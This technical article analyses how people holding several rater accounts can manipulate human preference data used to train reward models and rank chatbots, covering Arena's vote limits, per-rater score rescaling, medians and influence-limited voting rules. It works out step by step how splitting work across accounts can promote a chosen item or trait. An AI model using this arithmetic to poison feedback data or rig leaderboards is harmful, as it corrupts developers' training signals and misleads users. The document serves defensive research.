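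An outdated version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* listed Sybil attacks, in which one person uses many identities, as a security concern. The current leaderboard policy, last updated on April 30, 2026, sets no cap on votes, and Arena's *FAQ* invites people to submit as many as they like. Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* forbids having more than one account or manipulating the ranking with "excessive" votes, but doesn't specify how many votes are excessive.

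Arena limits how much people can use the models. In March 2026 it had rate limits for each model and for chats overall, partly to prevent automated use, and by June it had added a daily usage limit for everyone. In August it was testing a daily credit balance to replace the separate limits. Battle Mode, where people vote on anonymous models, doesn't use credits for text or code, so the credit balance doesn't restrict those votes.

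Arena relies more on filtering. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in September 2025 it began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. It later moved video voting from its Discord community, where members could vote on videos made from other people's prompts, to its own site, where only the prompt's author can vote. A second account can no longer add a vote to the same pair of videos, though its owner can still write a new prompt and vote on the result.

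Arena's data give some idea of how much a cap might matter among ordinary users. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* covers votes from April to July 2025, when one conversation could contain several votes on successive pairs of models. The longest conversation had 118 votes. About 70% of votes were the first in their conversation, and LMArena used only these in its statistics on topics and languages, so that long conversations wouldn't dominate. The leaderboard counted every vote, which lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, compared with a ranking based on first votes alone.

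The task probably explains part of that shift, because later votes are on answers that continue a conversation other models started. A cap of one vote per conversation would also be very easy to get round, since anyone can start a new chat.

### Tight caps, loose caps and costly accounts

A tight cap limits one account's influence but makes a second account more valuable. The table shows both effects in the running example, where each of the other 99 raters has one account and 120 comparisons. The last two columns show what someone with unlimited labour, such as a person using a machine, would need to gain half of all influence.

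| Cap per account | Largest share from 120 comparisons | Accounts needed for that share | Accounts needed for half the influence | Comparisons needed for half the influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% | 120 | 99 | 99 |
| 30 | 3.88% | 4 | 99 | 2,970 |
| 60 | 1.98% | 2 | 99 | 5,940 |
| 120 | 1% | 1 | 99 | 11,880 |
| 240 | 1% | 1 | 50 | 11,880 |
| 1,200 | 1% | 1 | 10 | 11,880 |

Lowering the cap from 1,200 to 120 comparisons per account raises the number of accounts an attacker needs from ten to 99. At 120, nobody with an ordinary workload gains from splitting their work across accounts. Lowering the cap further only makes the attack easier, because each account needs fewer comparisons. The attacker still needs 99 accounts, since the lower cap reduces each honest rater's contribution as much as it reduces each of the attacker's.

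When honest raters do different amounts of work, a tighter cap increases the number of accounts an outsider needs to match their combined influence but reduces the number of comparisons. With the ten raters who did 600 comparisons each and the 90 who did 67 each, the outsider would need 21 accounts and 12,030 comparisons under a cap of 600, or 100 accounts and 6,700 comparisons under a cap of 67. The tighter cap is therefore better if accounts are harder to get than labour, and the looser cap is better if labour is harder to get.

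*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) puts prices on both in a study of Chatbot Arena. If an attack takes N votes or other actions and each account allows m of them, its cost is

⌈N/m⌉ × (cost of an account) + N × (cost of an action) + a fixed set-up cost

where ⌈N/m⌉ is N/m rounded up. Without a limit, the attacker pays for one account and can use it for everything. With a limit, the bill for accounts grows with the size of the attack. The researchers conclude that such measures can make manipulation much more expensive but can't prevent it, since a rich attacker could hire many people to vote. Their formula holds N fixed, so a lower limit never reduces the cost. That suits a leaderboard whose honest votes are already in, but not a training set where the same cap also reduces the weight of honest raters.

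They suggest setting m at a quantile of honest use, such as the median. On a voting site, this restricts ordinary users little. In Community Alignment, capping each annotator's tasks at the median would stop about half the annotators from doing all the work they did and give many of them a reason to want a second account. A higher quantile would affect fewer honest people but let an attacker do more with each account.

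If a rater only wants money and has time for N comparisons, a second account under a cap of C comparisons per account lets them be paid for at most min(C, N − C) more. With N = 120 and 25 cents per comparison, that is $5 at a cap of 100, $15 at 60 and $7.50 at 30. The gain is largest when the cap is half of N. A very tight cap can therefore discourage people from opening extra accounts for pay, if verifying a new account costs them more than they would earn from the few comparisons it allows.

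That protection weakens when a worker can use the same account for many jobs, because the cost of opening it is spread over all of them. It fails when the worker rents an account for a share of the wage, as AlgorithmWatch found many doing. A lower cap then reduces the rent along with the wage, so the worker still profits from a second account, however few tasks it allows.

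## Rescaling each rater's scores before pooling

Weights and caps control how many of a rater's judgments count. When raters give scores instead of choosing between two responses, the size of each score also matters. Someone who uses the full 0 to 100 scale moves an item's average further than someone who stays between 80 and 90, even if both score the same items once. Per-rater normalization evens this out, but the result depends on which scores are grouped in one account, and a rater with several accounts can change the grouping.

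### How differently people use one scale

WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, ranks translation systems using human scores from 0 to 100. In 2022, annotators for six language pairs each scored a shared batch of about 100 translated segments. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (Knowles and Lo, 2024) uses those batches to compare annotators. One English–Japanese annotator never gave a score below 52, while most others gave some scores below 25. Another put 98 of 100 scores within a few points of one of three tick marks on the slider. A third used only five different scores, from 83 to 87.

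Rescaling can correct for differences in leniency and range, but not for disagreement about how items rank. The median rank correlation between pairs of English–Japanese annotators was only 0.25, where 1 means they put the items in the same order and about 0 means their orders are unrelated. For some pairs, it was slightly negative.

### The formulas

In the table, x is a raw score, n is the number of scores in the account, and m and s are their mean and standard deviation. M is the mean of all scores in the study, and C(x) is the number of scores in the account at or below x.

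| Method | Rescaled score | What every account then has |
|---|---|---|
| Centring | x − m | a mean of 0 |
| Mean scaling | x × M/m | a mean of M |
| z-score | (x − m)/s | a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 |
| Min-max scaling | (x − lowest)/(highest − lowest) | a lowest score of 0 and a highest of 1 |
| Percentile | C(x)/n | scores that depend only on rank |

All five methods use nothing but scores. A fitted slope and offset also use the predictions of a shared reward model. For rater j and a response with predicted reward r, the developer fits

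score = α_j × r + β_j + error

The slope α_j is how much rater j's score changes when the reward rises by one unit, and the offset β_j is the rater's score for a response with a reward of zero. The developer can put a score x on the common scale by computing (x − β_j)/α_j. The prediction r helps distinguish a lenient rater from one who received good responses, because good responses should also have high predicted rewards.

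### Where developers rescale

*QoNext* (2025), a study of how people experience AI models, had more than 70 people rate answers from 1 to 5 for overall impression, content and perceived speed. It converted the 15,768 ratings to z-scores by rater, rescaled them to a range of 1 to 5, and averaged them. *ReasonEdit* (2026) prepared training data for a reward model that evaluates image editing. Its annotators also scored from 1 to 5, but its researchers used percentiles because they judged z-scores a poor fit for a scale with so few steps. They averaged the annotators' percentiles and converted the averages to the matching points of a bell curve.

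Machine translation has a longer record of rescaling scores by rater. The WMT conference made 0 to 100 scores its main form of assessment in 2017 and standardized them by each assessor's mean and standard deviation, according to *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021). *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) also standardizes scores by worker, and finds that raw and standardized scores can rank systems differently.

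Riley, Deutsch and colleagues tested whether rescaling makes such rankings easier to reproduce in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024). They simulated many small studies from nearly 140,000 segment ratings by professional translators and checked how often a second study confirmed every significant difference in the first. They recommend z-scores only weakly, because the largest gains came in designs they advise against for other reasons. They more strongly recommend having the same rater score every system's output for a given input. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) follows Riley and colleagues in using z-scores.

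### Comparisons have no scale until someone fits one

Most RLHF data consist of choices between two responses, and a choice of A over B has no scale to correct. A rater's offset cancels out in the Bradley-Terry model, but a slope can remain, as in

P(A preferred to B) = σ( α_j × (r_A − r_B) )

where a larger α_j means that rater j chooses the better response more reliably. The developer can only estimate α_j by fitting a model to each account's choices.

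Graded comparisons, such as the −3 to 3 scores in HelpSteer3-Preference, have a scale, but a coarse one. Raj tried rescaling each rater's scores with a separate slope and offset on MultiPref, where annotators choose among five grades of preference. The improvement was 0.5%. A formula that had forecast the improvement to within 0.2 percentage points on four datasets of continuous ratings had predicted 18%. Raj's explanation is that the method assumes bell-shaped variation, which the five grades don't have.

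Scale also matters when each rater or group has its own reward model. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies groups that each submit one. Each group's rewards over all possible responses must either add up to 1 or have a maximum of 1, so no group can gain by multiplying all its rewards by ten. But a group whose true rewards for three responses are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 can still exaggerate by reporting 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which also add up to 1. Sun and colleagues prove that, without payments, a group that gives every response some reward but doesn't value them all equally can always gain by exaggerating in this way.

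Each group's rewards count in proportion to its reported size, which groups can overstate. If a pipeline treated every account as a group of one, someone who opened a second account with the same reward model would double their weight.

### When honest scores depend on the account

Suppose raters score every item at exactly its true worth. (This example and the later ones about splitting are calculations from the formulas, not published results.) One account rates five items worth 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Their mean is 7 and their standard deviation is √2, so the item worth 5 gets

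z = (5 − 7)/1.414 = −1.41

Another account rates items worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their mean is 3, and the same item, worth 5, gets +1.41. Min-max scaling gives it 0 in the first account and 1 in this one, because it stretches the scores of every account with at least two different scores to the full range. Neither rater was lenient or harsh, so the rescaling removed a real difference in quality between the two sets of items.

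A rater with two accounts can exploit this without misreporting anything. If the rater scores nine items worth 1 to 9 from one account, the item worth 5 gets a z-score of 0 and the item worth 6 gets 0.39. If the rater instead scores items 1 to 5 from one account and 6 to 9 from another, the item worth 5 gets +1.41 and the item worth 6 gets −1.34, so the worse item scores much higher. A check for inconsistent or dishonest scores would find nothing, because every score is the rater's true opinion.

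To do this, the rater must influence which account receives which item, for instance by skipping tasks. If the pipeline assigns items at random, the rater can't control the effect, but small accounts still add noise. The average quality of 120 random items typically differs from the true average by 0.09 standard deviations, and that of 30 items by 0.18. Riley and colleagues advise giving all outputs for one input to the same rater, which also helps here because each account then receives both good and bad answers to the same question.

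Knowles shows how the other items in a batch affected real rankings. If rescaling corrected only for differences between annotators, removing one system would not reorder the others. Knowles removed the human translations from WMT data for 2018 to 2020 and recalculated the z-scores. The order of the remaining systems changed in 4 of 21 rankings where annotators had scored isolated sentences and nearly every batch covered all the systems. It changed in 18 of 25 where annotators had scored sentences within documents and a batch often covered only some systems. Many of the changes were small swaps between systems of similar quality.

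WMT has also split annotators by accident. Knowles found that in data from Appraise, one of WMT's annotation tools, the "worker ID" identifies a batch of tasks. Calculations that use this ID treat one person as a new rater in every batch. The busiest English–Japanese annotator in 2022 completed the shared batch and 33 others, and would count as 34 raters if WMT normalized that data by batch. Knowles and Lo compared each annotator's raw scores with z-scores computed by batch from the same judgments. The rank correlation was usually above 0.9 but fell as low as 0.76.

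### Exaggeration from several accounts

Now suppose a rater wants to promote a single item. The rater gives that item the top score and every other item in the account the same low score. With n items and a gap of d between the two scores, the mean lies d/n above the low score and the standard deviation is d × √(n − 1)/n. The promoted item therefore gets

z = (d − d/n) / (d × √(n − 1)/n) = √(n − 1)

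The size of the gap cancels out, so a difference of one point works as well as a difference of 100. No score in an account with n scores can have a higher z-score than this.

With a labour budget of 100 ratings in one account, the item gets √99, or 9.95. With ten accounts of ten ratings, it gets √9, or 3, from each account and 30 in all. If 20 neutral raters each give the item a z-score of 0, its average is 9.95/21 = 0.47 with one account and 30/30 = 1.0 with ten. For k equal accounts the average is

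√( k × (100 − k) ) / (20 + k)

which peaks at 1.02 near 14 accounts. Beyond that, the accounts become too small to produce a high z-score. Fifty accounts with two ratings each give an average of only 0.71.

The calculation assumes that the rater can get the same item into every account and doesn't mind wasting the other ratings. If the pipeline picks items at random from a pool of 1,000, one account with 100 ratings has a 10% chance of receiving the item. Ten accounts with ten ratings each will receive it 0.1 times on average between them, the same expected number, but each appearance counts for 3 instead of 9.95, so splitting cuts the expected effect by 70%. A filter for nearly constant scores could also catch the attack, but WMT's existing filter wouldn't, because it removes only workers whose scores are all identical.

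The extra accounts help because they get around the limit of one rating per item, not because of the z-score itself. If the pipeline let one account rate the item ten times, ten top scores among its 100 would also get a z-score of 3 each, or 30 in total.

A rater who wants to steer a reward model will usually care about a trait, such as long answers, that appears in many responses. Suppose an account gives a high score to a responses with the trait and a low score to b without it. The z-scores of the responses with the trait then add up to √(ab). If the rater divides the same responses between two accounts, with a₁ and b₁ in one and a₂ and b₂ in the other, the combined total can't be higher, because

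√( (a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) ) ≥ √(a₁b₁) + √(a₂b₂)

Splitting therefore adds nothing to this attack when the rater has a fixed set of responses to score. It is a threat mainly when the score of one particular item matters.

### How the gain depends on the formula

The next table shows how far the same attack on a single item moves that item's average from the neutral value under each method. Raw scores run from 0 to 100. A neutral rater's score is 50 before rescaling, 0.5 after percentile or min-max scaling, and M after mean scaling. Percentiles use the midpoint of each group of tied scores, as in *ReasonEdit*, but omit the bell-curve step.

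| Method | One account of 100 | Ten accounts of ten | Ten accounts relative to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean scaling | 4.71 × M | 3 × M | 0.6 times |
| z-score | 0.47 | 1.0 | 2.1 times |
| Centring | 4.71 points | 30 points | 6.4 times |
| Percentile | 0.024 | 0.15 | 6.4 times |
| Min-max scaling | 0.024 | 0.17 | 7 times |
| No rescaling | 2.38 points | 16.7 points | 7 times |

The most that one account can add to an item follows a pattern similar to that of the account weights. It grows in proportion to n − 1 under mean scaling and to √(n − 1) under z-scores, and doesn't grow under min-max scaling. Among the weighting rules, splitting gained nothing under w(n) = n, some under √n and the most under equal weight.

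A method that rewards splitting only slightly can still be unsafe if it gives a single account too much influence. Under mean scaling, one account can make one score count as much as 100 average ones. Z-scores have a similar problem. If honest raw scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a rating of 100 is only 2.5 standard deviations above a neutral 50, but its z-score in the example is 9.95. If a developer capped z-scores at 3, one account would move the item by only 0.14, but ten accounts would still move it by 1.0 because none of their scores exceeds the cap.

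Knowles and Lo suggest calculating each annotator's mean and standard deviation from a shared calibration batch that everyone scores. This solves the problem when annotators score honestly, because the other items an account rates no longer affect its mean and standard deviation. It also makes extra accounts more work to set up. If each account must first score 100 shared items, someone with ten accounts must submit 1,000 ratings before all ten can be used.

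Taking each rater's mean and standard deviation from a shared batch removes the limit of √(n − 1) on a z-score from n ratings, which holds only because an extreme score also raises the standard deviation used to rescale it. A rater could score the shared batch with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2, then give a favoured item 100 and produce a z-score of 25 from one account. Knowles and Lo found that annotators mostly used the scale in the same way on the shared batch as on later ones, so a developer could look for accounts whose spread suddenly changes. They also mention replacing the mean and standard deviation with the median and the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores. That removes the limit too, because one extreme score barely changes the interquartile range.

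### Why an account's own scores are not enough

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) prove in *Robust Sparse Voting* that the problem with honest scores is not limited to z-scores. They consider sparse data, where each voter scores only a few of the items, as raters normally do. Their requirement is weak. If all voters agree on what the items are worth and differ only in how they use the scale, the pooled result should recover those values, up to a common scale and offset. They assume that enough voters score each item, and that any two voters have scored at least two of the same items, with each voter giving those items different scores.

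Under some mild conditions, any method fails if it rescales each voter's scores using only that voter's scores and then pools the results item by item. Z-scores and min-max scaling meet the conditions for rescaling, and the mean and the median meet those for pooling.

The proof uses items worth 1, 2, 3 and so on. Every voter scores the items worth 1 and 2 and one other item. Min-max scaling turns scores of 1, 2 and 10 into 0, 0.11 and 1, and scores of 1, 2 and 1,000 into 0, 0.001 and 1. Both third items get a 1, although one is worth 100 times as much as the other. With z-scores, both get about 1.41. As the number of items grows, the correlation between the pooled scores and the true values falls to zero, and adding more voters doesn't help.

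In this proof, every rater is honest and has only one account. Splitting a rater's scores across several accounts would make the problem worse because each account would have fewer scores.

### Scaling voters against each other

The same paper proposes Mehestan, a method that uses the items voters have in common. It begins with min-max scaling. Then, for every pair of voters n and m, it takes each pair of items where both voters scored one item higher than the other, and divides the gap between m's two scores by the gap between n's. The average of these ratios is, in effect, m's vote on how much to stretch n's scores. Mehestan combines these votes into a scaling factor for n, finds an offset in the same way from the remaining differences on shared items, and pools the adjusted scores.

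An example in the paper has four items worth −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half the voters score the first three items as −3, −2 and 0, and the other half score the last three as 0, 4 and 6. Min-max scaling turns the first group's scores into 0, 1/3 and 1, and the second group's into 0, 2/3 and 1. Averaging them at this point would give the four items 0, 1/6, 5/6 and 1. The middle gap would be four times as large as the outer ones, when it should be twice as large.

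Both halves scored the second and third items and put them 2/3 apart, so Mehestan doesn't stretch either scale. But one half scored these items 1/3 higher than the other. With enough voters, Mehestan moves that half's scores down by 1/6 and the other half's up by 1/6. The four items end up at −1/6, 1/6, 5/6 and 7/6, with gaps in the correct proportion of 1 to 2 to 1.

Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on 150 simulated voters and 300 items. Half the voters never scored the best fifth of the items, and the other half never scored the worst fifth. Mehestan recovered the true values once voters scored enough items, while min-max scaling followed by a median did not. When voters scored very few items, Mehestan did worse than min-max scaling with a median because too few voters had items in common.

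When voters are scaled against each other, every account also votes on how much other people's scores should vary, which gives an extra account a new use. A hostile voter can score two items almost equally to shrink the scale of someone who sees a large difference between them. Mehestan limits how far any one account can move a result, but the limit applies per account, not per person. If Mehestan took a plain average of these votes instead, and 20 honest voters, including the target, all voted for a factor of 1, one hostile account voting for a factor near 0 would lower the target's factor to about 0.95, and ten would lower it to about 0.67.

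### A slope and an offset for each rater

Raj's method, PEBS, puts raters on a common scale by using a reward model instead of the items that raters share. Raj trained one reward model on pooled preferences from PRISM, whose participants also scored responses from 0 to 100. For each of 1,394 participants, with 6 to 144 scores each, Raj fitted a line from the model's rewards to that person's scores and pulled that line toward the population average.

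To test the method, Raj predicted scores left out of the fitting. The root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical miss, was 27.13 points without any correction and 25.52 with one line for everybody. Separate lines for each person lowered it to 23.73, and adding the pull toward the average lowered it to 23.33, an 8.58% improvement over the single line. Most of the improvement came from the offset, which alone gave 7.46%, compared with 0.74% for the slope alone. The test is easier when other scores from the same conversation remain in the fitting data, and the improvement fell to 5.88% when Raj left out whole conversations.

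Splitting scores across accounts makes a rater's own correction less accurate. By Raj's estimates of the variances in PRISM, a person's own offset gets a weight of about n/(n + 4.8), where n is their number of scores, and the population average gets the rest. The weight is 0.96 for an account with 120 scores, 0.86 for 30 and 0.68 for ten. PEBS predicted worse than the common line with around three scores per person, and needed five per person to predict better.

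Splitting also doesn't give a rater more weight in the population slope. An account's weight is proportional to the sum of squared differences between the rewards of the responses it rated and their mean. Dividing the responses among several accounts can't increase the total of these sums, because each account's differences are from its own mean.

Extra accounts can still influence PEBS through its estimate of how much slopes vary across accounts, since each account counts equally in it. PEBS uses this estimate to set how strongly it pulls each rater's slope toward the average. Several accounts with extreme slopes would inflate the estimate, and PEBS would then rely more on everyone's individual slope. With 1,394 people in the data, a few such accounts would change little.

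Splitting gains little mainly because PEBS leaves the shared reward model unchanged. A rater with four accounts gets four personal corrections, which predict only that rater's scores. As long as a person's slope is positive, the correction doesn't change which of two responses scores higher. The share of pairs predicted correctly was 68.34% both with the common line and with PEBS. The rater's influence on the reward model still depends on how the developer weighted the preferences in training.

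This protection ends if a developer puts the corrected scores back into training. Raj relabelled preference pairs with the corrected scores and trained new language models on them. Accuracy on pairs from people outside the training data rose by 8.81 percentage points for one model and 12.90 for another. In such a pipeline, each account's slope and offset can change the labels, so an extra account can affect the finished model through its correction as well as its votes.

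## Medians, influence limits and weights earned from past accuracy

Some pooling methods have a proof that no single bad rater can do much harm. These proofs treat each account as a separate rater, so a person with several accounts may be able to do more harm than the proofs seem to allow.

### A median resists lies but not extra accounts

Suppose seven raters want a model's typical answer to be 100, 150, 200, 250, 300, 400 and 600 words long, and each prefers lengths closer to their own figure. If the developer uses the mean, the typical answer will be about 286 words long. The rater who wants 600 words can raise the mean to 600 by claiming to want 2,800.

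If the developer uses the median, the length is 250 words, and that rater can't gain by lying. A claim of 2,800 is still above the median, so it changes nothing, and a claim below 250 would make answers shorter. The same reasoning applies to every other rater, so the median is strategyproof.

The median does not resist extra accounts, because every two of them move it past one honest opinion. If the same rater opens two extra accounts and asks for 600 words from each, the median rises to 300. Four extra accounts raise it to 400, and six raise it to 600, because the rater then holds seven of the 13 accounts.

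Each extra account usually matters less in a larger group. With 99 other raters, a rater who places four accounts at the top of the range instead of one moves the median up by one and a half places, which changes the result little if opinions are closely spaced. The rater would need 100 accounts to choose the result outright.

A median counts one opinion per account regardless of how much work the account did, just as equal weighting per account does. A developer could instead use a weighted median, with each opinion weighted by the number of comparisons the account completed. A rater would then gain no influence by splitting a fixed amount of work across several accounts, as long as the accounts report the same opinion. But raters who do more work would again have more influence.

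The median is also strategyproof only if raters care about the result. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, assume that labelers want the system to select their own report. Under a median, the labelers in their model all converge on one arbitrary answer, which may differ from what any of them believes.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the median to preferences with many dimensions. They assume that a rater's reward for a response is a weighted sum of d known features, such as length and politeness, and that the weights differ between raters.

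Adding up the weights raters give each feature can reward lying. In one of Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples, response A has a value of 1/2 on each of two features, while response B has 3/4 on the first and 0 on the second. One rater cares only about the first feature, and another only about the second. If both are honest, A wins by 1 to 0.75, and the first rater gets a reward of 0.5. If the first rater pretends to dislike the second feature by reporting weights of 1 and −1, A's total falls to 0.5, so B wins and that rater gets 0.75.

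Their alternative is the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE is a maximum-likelihood estimate. It has four steps:

1. Fit a separate Bradley-Terry model to each rater's comparisons, which gives one estimate of the d weights per rater.
2. Put a confidence set around each estimate. With k raters and n comparisons each, its radius is proportional to √((d + log(k/δ))/n), so that all the true weights lie inside their sets with probability at least 1 − δ.
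3. Choose one point from each set and take the median for each feature separately. Doing this for every possible choice of points gives a whole set of medians.
4. For each policy, meaning a way of choosing responses, find the median in that set under which the policy does worst. Select the policy with the best worst case.

The method also assumes that the developer can adjust each feature independently of the others. Raters then vote separately on whether the model should have more or less of each feature. If the raters' weights were known exactly, the method would be strategyproof, because exaggerating a weight wouldn't change its sign, and reversing the sign could only push the model away from what the rater wants.

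With limited data, a rater may have a weak preference whose confidence set includes zero. Exaggerating can then help, because it moves the whole set to one side. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a rater's gain from lying is at most

constant × κ_i × √( (d + log(k/δ)) / n )

The factor κ_i is large when the comparisons shown to rater i give little information about some of the policies the developer could choose. If κ_i stays the same, collecting four times as many comparisons from every rater halves the bound.

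### Strategyproof methods can do k times worse

Without the assumption about independent features, strategyproofness can greatly reduce the labelers' average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any strategyproof RLHF method does k times worse on this measure than the best policy, where k is the number of labelers.

Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. Under that theorem, a strategyproof voting rule without lotteries must always follow the same voter if it can produce at least three outcomes. Suppose 100 raters judge several responses. One is worth 1 to the rater whom the rule follows and nothing to the other 99. Another is worth slightly less than 1 to that rater and 1 to everyone else. The rule picks the first, so the average reward is 0.01 instead of almost 1.

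A lottery that picks a random rater's favourite response is strategyproof, but it doesn't solve the problem because its average reward can be very low. If each rater has a different favourite and all of them rank the same response a close second, the lottery gives an average reward of about 0.01, while the shared second choice would give almost 1.

Extra accounts hardly change this theorem, since going from 100 accounts to 103 only lowers the worst case from 1/100 to 1/103 of the best policy. A larger problem is that the average now counts one person's reward four times, so even the "best" policy favours that person. The lottery has the same weakness, because it would follow the rater with four accounts 3.88% of the time.

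### Splitting under the Pessimistic Median

Kleine Buening and colleagues don't consider extra accounts, so this analysis is based on their formulas. In the running example, a rater splits 120 comparisons into four accounts of 30. Each account has a quarter of the data, which doubles the bound on its gain from lying. The rater can lie from all four accounts and gain up to the doubled bound from each, so the combined bound is eight times the original, ignoring the small change in the logarithm and any change in κ_i. For m equal accounts, it grows by a factor of m^1.5.

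A looser bound doesn't prove that the rater would gain that much. But even the looser bound compares lying with honesty only for a fixed list of accounts, so it doesn't cover the simplest benefit of splitting, which is what a rater gains by opening three more accounts and answering honestly from each.

Suppose four raters have estimated weights of −1.2, −0.9, −0.8 and +1.5 on a single feature, such as how often the model uses lists, each with a margin of 0.5 either way. A fifth rater wants more lists and splits a fixed number of comparisons equally among their accounts. Each account's margin grows with the square root of the number of accounts. For simplicity, the table assumes that all of the fifth rater's accounts give the same estimate.

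| Fifth rater's accounts | Range of medians if the estimate is +2 | Result | Range of medians if the estimate is +0.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.3 to −0.3 | fewest lists | −1.3 to −0.3 | fewest lists |
| 2 | −0.15 to 0.85 | medium | −0.70 to 0.50 | medium |
| 3 | 1.0 to 2.0 | most lists | −0.27 to 1.47 | medium |

When the range includes zero, the cautious choice is a medium number of lists, because either extreme might make things worse. A rater with a strong preference needs only three accounts to go from the fewest lists to the most. If the preference is weak, three accounts get the rater only a medium number, because each account has too little data to show which way it leans. The rater can fix this by exaggerating the preference from all three accounts. Splitting therefore gives raters a new reason to lie, even though the method was designed to remove such reasons.

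Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound how far the chosen policy falls short of the best one when raters are honest. One part of the bound shrinks roughly as 1/√k, because the median of many independent opinions lies close to their mean. The other grows roughly as k/√n, because the method has to estimate every rater's weights. If all 100 raters split their work into four accounts each, k rises to 400 and n falls to 30. The first part then halves and the second grows eightfold, again ignoring logarithms and changes in coverage. Even the halving would not be a real improvement, because the formula assumes that each account's weights are drawn independently, and the extra accounts belong to the same people.

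### Limiting how far one account can move a score

A different approach limits each account's effect directly. Allouah and colleagues call a voting method L-Lipschitz resilient if removing any one voter's scores changes each item's result by at most L. With such a method, F malicious voters can move a result by at most F × L.

An ordinary median fails this test. If half the voters give an item one score and half give it another, a single extra vote can move the median to either score, however far apart they are. If an item has no honest scores, one account can set the median alone. This matters for reward modelling, where many responses have only one judgment.

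Allouah and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pulls the result toward zero, a neutral score. Their quadratically regularized median is the value of z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ |z − score_n|

where the sum runs over the voters who scored the item. Each voter above z pulls it up with a force of one, and each voter below pulls it down equally hard. The penalty pulls z back toward zero with a force of z/L. When z settles between two scores, it therefore equals L times the number of voters above it minus the number below.

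The next table shows the effect of hostile accounts that all give an item a score of 5, with L = 0.1. Each cell lists the regularized median, then the ordinary median.

| Hostile accounts | No other scores | 20 honest scores of 0 | 10 honest scores of −1 and 10 of +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 / 5 | 0 / 0 | 0.1 / 1 |
| 4 | 0.4 / 5 | 0 / 0 | 0.4 / 1 |
| 10 | 1.0 / 5 | 0 / 0 | 1.0 / 1 |
| 50 | 5.0 / 5 | 3.0 / 5 | 3.0 / 5 |

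The rule works well against one account, even on an item that nobody else scored. But on an unscored or evenly divided item, each extra account can move the result by another 0.1, so someone with ten accounts can move it ten times as far as someone with one. Items on which honest accounts agree are much better protected, because hostile accounts have no effect until they outnumber the honest ones.

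A developer who expects people to hold four accounts could cut L to a quarter, but a lower L requires more honest voters. Mehestan, the scaling method that Allouah and colleagues build on this median, is guaranteed to recover values that all voters agree on once each item has more than

(8/L) × (largest gap between true values / smallest gap)²

voters. For items worth −2, −1, 1 and 2, the largest gap is four times the smallest. At L = 0.1 the guarantee requires more than 1,280 voters per item, and at L = 0.025 more than 5,120. These numbers are sufficient, and fewer voters may be enough in practice.

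In simulations, Allouah and colleagues found that Mehestan was much more robust with L set to 0.1 than with no limit, and only slightly less accurate when everyone was honest. Their malicious voters all submitted the same random scores, as one person with many accounts might. Because those scores weren't chosen to raise or lower a particular item, the test doesn't show how well Mehestan resists someone who targets one.

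The guarantee can apply to people rather than accounts if voters can have unequal voting rights. In the general version, a result moves by at most L for each unit of voting right that changes. If an account's voting right is proportional to its number of comparisons, splitting 120 comparisons among four accounts leaves their total voting right unchanged. If a developer knows which accounts belong to the same person, it can divide one unit among them.

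*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes a pipeline that assigns voting rights by trust. The pipeline runs Tournesol, a website where people compare YouTube videos to decide which ones should be recommended more widely. Users gain trust by verifying an email address at a domain where it is hard to get several, or when other users vouch for them. With Tournesol's settings, one user's vouches can add at most four times that user's own trust in total, both directly and through chains of vouches. Creating more accounts doesn't raise this limit.

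Untrusted accounts still get some weight, but they share an allowance for each video, equal to 2 plus a tenth of the total trust of everyone who compared it. Suppose ten fully trusted users and three honest newcomers compare a video publicly. The allowance is 3, so each newcomer gets a full vote. If someone then adds 27 fake accounts, all 30 untrusted accounts get a tenth of a vote each. The fakes hold 2.7 of the 13 votes, and adding more could never give them more than 3. This limits their power over trusted users, but it doesn't protect the newcomers, whose combined weight drops from 3 votes to 0.3.

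### Limits based on a group's share of the population

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) limits the influence of groups, where a group is everyone who ranks the same response first. The policy chooses among responses at random, and the axiom of population-bounded manipulability limits the probability a group can secure for its favourite response by misreporting its preferences. For a group with a share w of the population, the limit is γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and the two constants add up to 1. Only a group that makes up the whole population could then make its favourite certain.

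Their method uses pairwise comparisons to estimate the share of people who rank each response first. For each response i, it finds u_i, the lowest rate at which i wins against any rival. People who rank i first would choose it in every comparison, so their share can't be larger than u_i. The policy then chooses each response with a probability proportional to u_i.

The method of Kim and colleagues makes the policy less sensitive to extra accounts when opinion is closely divided. Suppose 51 of 100 raters prefer B to A, and the other 49 prefer A. Standard RLHF without regularization would always choose B. If one supporter of A opens three more accounts and does a full workload from each, A leads by 52 to 51 and standard RLHF would always choose A. Under Kim and colleagues' method, the same accounts raise A's probability from 49% to 50.5%.

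The proven bound on manipulation is looser. A group's favourite gets a probability of at most

u / (u + 1 − w)

which is never more than (1 + w)/2. Suppose ten of 100 raters prefer response A to its strongest rival, and only one of the ten ranks it first. Then u is 10% and w is 1%, so that rater can raise A's probability to at most 9.2%. With three more full-time accounts, u rises to 12.6% and w to 3.9%, and the limit becomes 11.6%. The theorem still holds, but w is now the rater's share of the accounts and no longer their share of the population.

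The method needs only pooled comparisons, so a rater's apparent share of the population depends on how the developer weights them. A rater can inflate that share by submitting more comparisons if every comparison counts equally, or by opening more accounts if every account does.

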